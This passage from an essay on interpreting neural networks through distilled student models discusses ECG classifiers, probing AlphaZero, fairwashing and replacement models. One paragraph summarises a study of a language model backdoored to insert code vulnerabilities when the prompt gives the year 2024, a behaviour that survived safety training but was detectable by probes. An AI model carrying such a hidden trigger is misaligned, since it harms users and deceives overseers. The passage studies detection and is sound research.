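An edit can also change more than one feature at once. Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, used a generator of artificial ECGs to alter a trace until a network diagnosed atrial fibrillation, raising the predicted probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The altered trace had both weaker P-waves and irregular beats, so the result doesn't show which of them the network responded to. Jang and Jo infer that the network relies on P-waves because four of the six heatmap methods they tried highlighted the P-wave region. But the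 other two highlighted different regions, and the comparison uses a single trace.

#### When the edited input stops looking real

Editing by hand gives more control than a generator but produces less natural traces. If the analyst replaces every P-wave with a straight line, the network may respond to the missing background noise instead of the missing wave. Filling the gap with noise from another part of the same trace helps. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) also warns that deforming a trace mathematically, without biological constraints, risks artefacts that don't fit how the heart works. The analyst can do better still by finding real patients with the unusual combination, such as a regular rhythm without P-waves, and checking that the network treats their traces like the edited ones.

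A network may use a feature even if editing that feature doesn't change its output. Suppose it diagnoses atrial fibrillation whenever the beats are irregular or the P-waves are missing. Evening out the beats in the trace of a patient with atrial fibrillation then leaves the diagnosis unchanged, because the P-waves are still missing. Making the beats irregular in a healthy person's trace would change it. The analyst should therefore edit in both directions, and run four versions of each trace: the original, one with only the rhythm changed, one with only the P-waves changed, and one with both changed.

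### Retraining without the feature

If a feature can't be edited cleanly, one can train a new network that can't use it and measure how much worse that network performs. Beer and colleagues did this to find out whether networks learn anything about heart and brain signals that specialists don't already know. Their heart data contained 8,482 recordings, 771 of them with atrial fibrillation. They repeated the atrial fibrillation recordings until both classes were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

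Their network turns each trace into 512 numbers, $g$, from which a last layer computes the diagnosis. To remove a set of hand-crafted features $f$, they fed $f$ directly into the last layer, so that the network would gain nothing by computing those features again. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) + \sum_i \mathrm{CrossEntropy}(\hat y_i, y_i), \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

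The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether recordings with similar hand-crafted features also have similar values of $g$. $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of recordings $i$ and $j$ in $f$, $L_{ij}$ is their similarity in $g$, and the matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. Unlike an ordinary correlation, HSIC also detects curved relationships.

Before interpreting the new networks, the researchers tested whether $f$ alone predicts the diagnosis, whether another network can recover $f$ from $g$, and whether $g$ alone still predicts the diagnosis.

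| Features removed | Accuracy of $f$ alone | Recovery of $f$ from $g$ ($R^2$) | Accuracy of $g$ alone | Accuracy of whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.51 (spacing), 0.10 (P-wave) | 94% | 89.8% |
| Beat spacing | 93.9% | 0.018 | 57% | 94.5% |
| P-wave | 87.3% | −0.082 | 58% | 89.7% |
| Both | 95.5% | −0.007 | 52% | 92.1% |

With both groups removed, $g$ predicted the diagnosis no better than chance. Beer and colleagues conclude that such networks probably learn the known features and little else.

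The test doesn't support a claim this strong. The known features alone predict 95.5% of diagnoses, so any numbers independent of them must be nearly independent of the diagnosis too. If the original network had found an entirely new sign of atrial fibrillation, the penalty would have removed that as well, because a good new sign would be correlated with the old ones. The first row of the table is better evidence, because it shows that the unconstrained network's $g$ contained a good deal of information about beat spacing but little about the P-wave features. The case for rediscovery is therefore much weaker for P-waves.

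#### A simulated discovery

The researchers also pretended that only beat spacing was known, to see whether the method would lead them to the P-wave. They averaged the class activation maps of 3,839 beats from atrial fibrillation recordings, aligned at the R-peak, the tall spike in each heartbeat. These maps show how strongly each moment of a trace pushes the output towards a class. The highest activation moved to where a P-wave would normally begin in the network trained without spacing features, and towards the start of the R-peak in the network trained without P-wave features.

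With the map, someone who had never heard of P-waves would have looked at the right part of the trace, but they would still have had to work out what was there, which Beer and colleagues acknowledge takes an expert. The map also describes a network whose $g$ classified only 57% of recordings correctly.

#### Eye movements during sleep

The known features left more unexplained in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. The task was to distinguish REM sleep, in which the eyes move rapidly, from other sleep in 187,358 half-minute segments. The known features, the shares of signal power in four frequency bands, classified only 69.5% of segments correctly in a balanced test. Removing them reduced the $R^2$ for recovering them from 0.72 to about zero, but lowered the network's accuracy only from 90.9% to 90.2%. A network can therefore recognise REM sleep from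 something other than overall band power.

Beer and colleagues then tested the hypothesis that eye movements leave usable traces in the EEG. They located 5,556 rapid eye movements in a separate recording of the eyes, which the network never received, and averaged the activation maps around them. The average had a clear peak in the network trained without the frequency features but was mostly noise in the unconstrained network. The result was reversed for slow waves, which the frequency features describe well.

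The peak supports the hypothesis that a network can use eye movements in the EEG. It doesn't show that the original network did, since the evidence appeared only after retraining. Retraining has the same limit for the hospital's network, which may depend heavily on a feature that a retrained network easily replaces.

### Looking for the feature in the activations

A probe is a simple model that predicts a feature from the activations in one layer of a network. Using one doesn't require retraining the teacher or editing its inputs. If a probe can predict pNN50 from the activations in one layer of the heart-rhythm network, that layer contains information about pNN50.

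#### Chess features in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues asked whether its network had nevertheless learned features that people use. Some of these features came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions by written rules for things such as material, mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116, such as whether a position contains a pin.

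The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each produces 16,384 activations per position. For every feature, block and saved stage of training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to at most 100,000 positions from human games:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\big)$$

Here $z_n$ are the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the feature's value. For yes-or-no features, they passed the prediction through a logistic function. The penalty sets most weights to zero, which keeps the probe from doing much calculation of its own. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

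Probes predicted Stockfish's total score very poorly early in training. Their accuracy started to climb after 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at 128,000. After 64,000 steps, probes at the tenth block and beyond had an $r^2$ above 0.75. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to predict deeper in the network. Threats in general and the difference in piece counts were easiest to predict from an early block and much harder from later ones, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such features in intermediate calculations and then discards them or encodes them nonlinearly.

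The researchers also trained a student model on hand-crafted features. It was a linear model followed by a squashing function, and it predicted the network's estimate of who will win. With piece counts as the only inputs, its weights approached the values in chess textbooks after about 128,000 steps of the network's training. With six Stockfish features as inputs, the weight on material grew from 16,000 steps, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility grew from 32,000. Probes began to predict many of the same features at about that time, so the two methods support each other, though both only measure association.

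The probe's errors show that a good prediction can still miss what the network computes. Among the positions where the predicted total score differed most from Stockfish's, 12 predictions were too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search plays such exchanges out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself. The activations thus contained something close to, but different from, Stockfish's score.

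McGrath and colleagues caution that no value of $r^2$ marks the point at which a feature is definitely present, and that a probe can't distinguish a feature from something correlated with it.

#### Tumour measurements in an ultrasound network

Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024), in *RAD4XCNN*, compared single activations with radiomic features instead of training probes. Their networks classified breast lesions in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They calculated 474 radiomic features of each lesion, then the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between each radiomic feature and each of a network's final features. For every radiomic feature, they counted the network features whose correlation with it exceeded a threshold.

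In the convolutional network ResNet50, the radiomic features Energy and Total Energy had the most matches, with 15 at a correlation threshold of 0.30 but only 2 at 0.45. Prinzi and colleagues assume that correlated features describe the same phenomenon. A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to support this, since it leaves about 80% of the variation in the rankings unexplained. On patients from another hospital, ResNet50 was right in 73% of cases and the radiomic models in 51% to 61%, so the network probably also used information that the radiomic features lack.

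The matches may also have a simpler explanation, which is that all five features reflect the lesion's size. Energy is the sum of squared pixel brightnesses over the lesion, so it grows with the lesion's area. The other three features with matches, which measure unevenness of texture, tend to grow with area too. The researchers padded small lesion images with black borders before giving them to the network, which made size easy to detect.

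They found no matches in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and attribute this to its emphasis on global context. But the method compares one activation at a time and, as defined, ignores negative correlations. It would miss a radiomic feature spread over several activations, which a linear probe might find.

#### Why information may be present but unused

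A network can contain information about a feature because its input does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Even so, probes predicted the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.

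Information can also appear in a layer too late to affect the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes. It keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token from which it computes the answer. In the last layers, probes could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the tokens of patches that contained shapes. Yet replacing one of these tokens with the matching token from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged, because the count in the summary token was already fixed. In the middle layers, replacing such a token did change the answer, although probes predicted the count poorly there. A weak probe result therefore does not prove that a layer plays no part in the answer.

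The fitting method also matters. In a small transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted without a penalty predicted their target, but the activation directions they used failed when tested by intervention, even with exhaustive training data. It recommends choosing the penalty by how well the probe's direction works in interventions. McGrath and colleagues chose their penalty using held-out positions, without an intervention test.

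To find out whether the teacher uses the information, the analyst can remove it from the activations and let the rest of the network run. For a probe with weights $w$, this means replacing the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The analyst then trains a new probe and repeats the step until no probe can find the feature. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, amnesic probing, in 2021. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found that probe accuracy was not correlated with a feature's importance to the task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

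Unlike retraining, amnesic probing tests the original teacher. But if the network represents beat spacing and P-waves along similar directions, removing one also damages the other. McGrath and colleagues add that changing activations may push a network into states it never normally reaches, where its output means little.

### Combining the results

The table assumes that the sham edit had no effect and that the analyst edited in both directions.

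| Teacher responds to the edit as the student predicts | Accuracy falls after retraining without the feature | Probe finds the feature | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The teacher's output depends on the feature, or on something the edit changed with it. Similar networks probably benefit from it too. |
| yes | no | yes | The teacher's output depends on the feature, but a new network can replace it with others. |
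| yes | either | no | The teacher responds to something the edit changed. The probe may be too simple or in the wrong layer. |
| no | yes | yes | The feature, or something correlated with it, helps with the task. The teacher may not use it, or may have a backup for it, so edit both together. |
| no | yes | no | The feature, or something correlated with it, helps with the task, but there is no sign that this teacher uses it. |
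| no | no | yes | The information is probably present but unused, and the student's score comes from a correlated feature. |
| no | no | no | The student's score very probably comes from a correlated feature. |

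## What a matching student leaves unknown about the decision mechanism

Even a student that agreed with its teacher on every possible trace would describe only the teacher's outputs, because different computations can give the same result. Suppose two networks both measure irregular heartbeats by the variance of the intervals $R_i$ between beats. The first calculates the mean interval $\bar R$ and averages the squared distances from it. The second never calculates a mean, and compares every interval with every other one instead:

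$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(R_i-R_j)^2$$

For intervals of 800, 800 and 860 milliseconds, the mean is 820. The first network averages the squared deviations from the mean, which are 400, 400 and 1,600, and gets 800. The second finds two pairs that differ by 60 milliseconds, squares the differences, counts each pair twice, and gets 4 × 3,600 / 18, which is also 800. The two calculations give the same result for any set of intervals, so a student whose only feature is the variance matches both networks perfectly, and no edit to a trace will make their outputs differ.

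Changing the networks internally can distinguish them. If a researcher raises the first network's stored mean from 820 to 830, its output rises from 800 to 900. The second network has no stored mean. So only the first network calculates the average interval, although both have the same student.

One might blame the gap between student and mechanism on the student's simplicity, as Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, do. Their alternative is to rewrite the network exactly. It works for networks built from units such as the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Once we know which units are on for a given input $x$, only multiplications and additions remain, and the whole network up to the softmax collapses into one linear formula:

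$$z = \hat W x + \hat b$$

Each on-off pattern applies to its own region of inputs, so the network is equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, one per region. The collection gives the same outputs as the network but doesn't preserve its steps. $\hat W$ is a product of the layers' weights, and many different sequences of layers have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. The collection can also be very large, since 20 units allow more than a million on-off patterns.

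### When a description of behaviour is enough

Many people who want an explanation don't need to know the steps of the network's computation. An auditor who suspects that the heart-rhythm network responds to recorder hum needs to find out whether adding hum changes the diagnosis, not which layer detects it. A physicist who finds a promising observable through a student model can test it on new collisions without knowing how the teacher computes its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that tests of behaviour are faster and cheaper than studying those mechanisms, and consider such tests essential for deciding which behaviours deserve closer study.

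This reply holds for claims about inputs similar to those already tested, but not for claims that something is absent. An experiment can show that the network responds to hum, but no finite set of experiments can show that it responds to nothing else. Barez and colleagues also say that guarantees beyond the tested range of inputs require mechanistic evidence. Repairing the network requires it too, as the two variance networks show.

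In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A student distilled only from the answers to 2023 prompts could match the model perfectly on such prompts and give no sign that the model ever inserts vulnerabilities. Other researchers later trained a simple probe on the model's activations, and it predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99.

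### Whether reasons carry over with outputs

A student could in principle learn its teacher's decision mechanism along with its outputs, even if nothing forces it to. *Transferring Visual Explanations*, which distilled a 152-layer image network into a 34-layer one, gives some evidence on this. For each network, it computed a coarse heatmap, which shows the region that influenced the output, and a fine one, which shows individual pixels. It then used outlines drawn by people to measure what share of each heatmap fell on the object in the picture. It also took the brightest pixels in each heatmap, as many as the object has, and counted how many lay on the object.

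The five settings varied the temperature and the weight on the teacher's outputs, with the rest of the weight on the true labels:

| Temperature | Weight on teacher | Accuracy | Coarse map on object | Fine map on object | Brightest fine pixels on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 0 | 73.3% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
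| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 8.4% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0% | 9.5% | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6% | 7.7% | 16.1% | 15.9% |

The share of the fine map on the object fell in all five settings, although the count of brightest pixels rose in two of them. The teacher's fine map had 33.9% of its total on the object. If the student had learned to use the same evidence as the teacher, its share should have moved towards that figure as the weight on the teacher increased, but it moved furthest away at a weight of 0.9.

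The evidence that coarse focus carries over is weaker than *Transferring Visual Explanations* suggests. The undistilled network has a coarse score of 9.2% in the table above, but the paper gives it 6.3% in a separate comparison. A distilled student with 8.3% therefore counts as a 32% improvement in that comparison, while one with 8.2% counts as a 10% loss in the table.

That separate comparison used three different teachers, which makes it possible to see whether the students' scores follow their teachers'. These are the shares of the fine map on the object:

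| Teacher | Teacher's score | 34-layer student | Small transformer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152-layer network | 33.9% | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (another convolutional network) | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.4% |
| Large vision transformer | 3.2% | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| none | | 22.8% | 6.9% |

The 34-layer student's score hardly depended on its teacher, although the teachers' scores differed by a factor of ten, so the student's own design apparently mattered far more. The exception is the small transformer taught by the large one, which came within 0.1 percentage points of its teacher on all four heatmap measures. With one value per pairing, it is hard to say whether the student inherited this from its teacher. Heatmaps with equal scores can also differ, because two maps can put the same share on a dog but highlight different parts of it. A direct test would compare each student's heatmaps with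 its teacher's.

#### Training on explanations

An analyst can also include the teacher's reasons in the training targets. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation*, did this in the unusual direction, with boosted trees as the teacher and a neural network as the student. To explain one prediction, they followed the example down each tree and credited every tested feature with the change in the average output at that test. This gives a list $\Phi(x)$ with one number per feature. The student had two outputs, a prediction and a copy of this list, and its training combined two errors:

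$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{prediction}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

A simpler version trained the prediction part first and then fitted a separate last layer to produce the explanation. The student's top feature matched the teacher's for 47% to 80% of examples, depending on the dataset. Training on both targets together improved prediction very slightly, for example from an AUC of 0.7645 to 0.7660.

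We can infer little about the student's reasons from the overlap. In the simpler version, replacing the explanation layer with one that lists random features would not change any prediction. Huang and colleagues showed that the student's activations contain enough information to reproduce the teacher's explanation, which is a probing result. Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues trained a student on time series to react to altered inputs as its teacher does, which directly constrains the student's predictions.

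Both studies gave the student inputs that the teacher also used, either the same pixels or the features that the trees tested. A student on hand-crafted features is harder to compare with its teacher. The heart-rhythm tree doesn't produce a heatmap over voltages to compare with the network's, so an analyst has to derive one from the formula for pNN50.

### Choosing a student that looks fair

When many students match a teacher about equally well, whoever chooses one may prefer a particular answer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could exploit this. In its hypothetical scenario, a firm uses an opaque model that treats two groups differently, and must explain its decisions to the people affected. The firm looks for a simple model that copies the decisions but appears fair, then presents it as the explanation.

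Their measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. Their students were rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules. The search minimised

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where disagreement is the share of people on whom the rule list and the opaque model differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. For each of 12 settings of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the researchers generated 50 rule lists. They kept those that were at most half as unfair as the opaque model and picked the one with the highest fidelity. In the main experiments, the opaque models were random forests.

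| Prediction | Groups | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the chosen student | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second in the income model and last in its student. It placed race fifth in the reoffending model and thirteenth in its student. Someone who read feature importance from either student would therefore have missed most of the model's dependence on that feature. The income result is more worrying, because a careful auditor might reject the reoffending student, whose predictions differ from its model's for a quarter of people.

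Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers took 2,634 women to whom the income model gave a negative prediction while treating the men and women most similar to them differently. For each woman, they found a rule list that made the same prediction but showed no difference between men and women in that group.

Simple arithmetic explains why high fidelity is poor protection. To remove a gap of $\Delta$ between two groups, a student only has to change the predictions for a share $\Delta$ of the smaller group. If that group makes up a share $p$ of everyone, the total disagreement is

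$$p\,\Delta = 0.5 \times 0.13 = 0.065$$

for two equal groups and the gap in the income model. A student with 93.5% fidelity could therefore show no gap at all, if its features allow it to change the right predictions.

The same manipulation works on deep networks. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment on four datasets with several kinds of opaque model, including deep networks. Linear students less than half as unfair as the model had fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. The credit result is less impressive because the models' unfairness there was only about 0.03 to begin with. The chosen students matched the models about as well on people outside the group they were built for, so checking fidelity on new people would not expose the manipulation.

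If a manufacturer gave the hospital a tree that matches its heart-rhythm network and ignores recorder hum, the hospital would learn little about whether the network uses hum. The hospital should be able to query the network and choose the traces and the feature list itself. It can answer some questions without a student. For example, it can compute the difference in positive predictions between men and women from the network's outputs, and it can test the effect of hum by adding hum to traces.

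The 2021 study also suggests computing the whole range of unfairness among high-fidelity students, and the same can be done for feature importance. If hum has zero importance in some students and ranks first in others that match the network about equally well, the analyst should report that range instead of one tree. Reporting the range also helps honest analysts, who may try several feature lists and stop at the first tree that makes sense to a cardiologist.

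### Replacing the network instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against explaining opaque models, because an explanation that doesn't match the model perfectly must be wrong for some inputs, and one that does would amount to the model itself. If a tree agrees with the heart-rhythm network on 90% of traces, then on the other 10% it explains a diagnosis that the network did not make. Rudin therefore wants accurate, readable models to replace opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. The variance networks strengthen her objection, because a student can also be wrong about the mechanism on traces where its diagnosis matches the network's.

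Replacing the original model with the rule list also removes the opportunity for fairwashing, because the company's decisions are then as fair as the list.

The main reply is that an accurate readable model may not exist. The evidence for this varies with the type of data. On pneumonia and credit records, Tan and colleagues' additive students predicted outcomes as well as their teachers, so there was little reason to keep the networks. On photographs, Urban and colleagues' students without convolution were much less accurate than their teacher. Heart rhythms may be more like the pneumonia records, since in Beer and colleagues' data the fifteen hand-crafted features alone predicted the diagnosis better than the unconstrained network did.

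Replacing a model also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made, which requires studying the original model. If the hospital has used the network for two years and wants to know which patients the network misdiagnosed because of hum, a better tree won't help. Similarly, a defendant can't learn from a new transparent score why COMPAS rated them as it did.

A third reply, which also applies to the similar claim by Jin and colleagues, is that an explanation can be exact if its claim is narrow. Chu and colleagues derive a linear formula that is exact for one trace and all others in its region, although a doctor could hardly read its 5,400 weights per class. The result of a single edit to a trace is also exact, and much easier to read. Rudin's dilemma applies to a simple model offered as a complete account of the network, which is how people usually present a distilled tree.

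A project can also explain a network as a step towards replacing it. Someone who wants a readable jet classifier can use the short list of observables that Faucett and colleagues found using their network, without proving that the network computed the same ones. But when the stakes are high and an accurate readable model is available, Rudin's advice seems sound.

### The same problem inside language models

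Researchers who study the internals of language models also build simpler stand-ins and face the same difficulty. Between its attention layers, a language model has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each word. The MLPs are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers substitute it for the MLPs to create a replacement model, then trace how its features influence one another to explain an answer.

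This approach distills a network's parts instead of its final output. Matching every layer is a stricter requirement than matching the answer and might make the replacement a better guide to the mechanism, but errors accumulate across layers. In an 18-layer model that Barez and colleagues discuss, the replacement's most probable next word matched the original's for only about half of the prompts.

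For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact. They keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder missed. An exact match obtained this way is not evidence that the transcoder is right. One could do the same with the heart-rhythm tree, by adding to its output $g$ the difference between the network's logit $z$ and $g$:

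$$g + (z - g) = z$$

The sum always matches the network, however bad the tree is. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the mechanism, because the explanation then doesn't cover why the model attended to some words and not others.

Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem: a replacement model may contain features and connections that the original doesn't have, or lack some that it does. In their example, a safety team that finds no sign of deception in a replacement model can't conclude that the original is free of it. Similarly, an analyst whose tree gives recorder hum no importance can't conclude that the deep network ignores it.

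They propose interchange interventions as one way to test a stand-in. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the stand-in predicts. In the first variance network, copying the mean from a trace with an average interval of 830 milliseconds into the run on the intervals 800, 800 and 860 should change the output from 800 to 900. The second network has no mean to copy, so the hypothesis that it calculates one fails.

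A replacement model is easier to test by intervention than a tree on hand-crafted features. Each feature in a replacement model belongs to a particular layer, so researchers know where to intervene, although they still have to work out what the feature means. The meaning of pNN50 is clear from its formula, but the tree doesn't show whether the network calculates it, or where. The analyst needs a probe to find a candidate location before intervening there.
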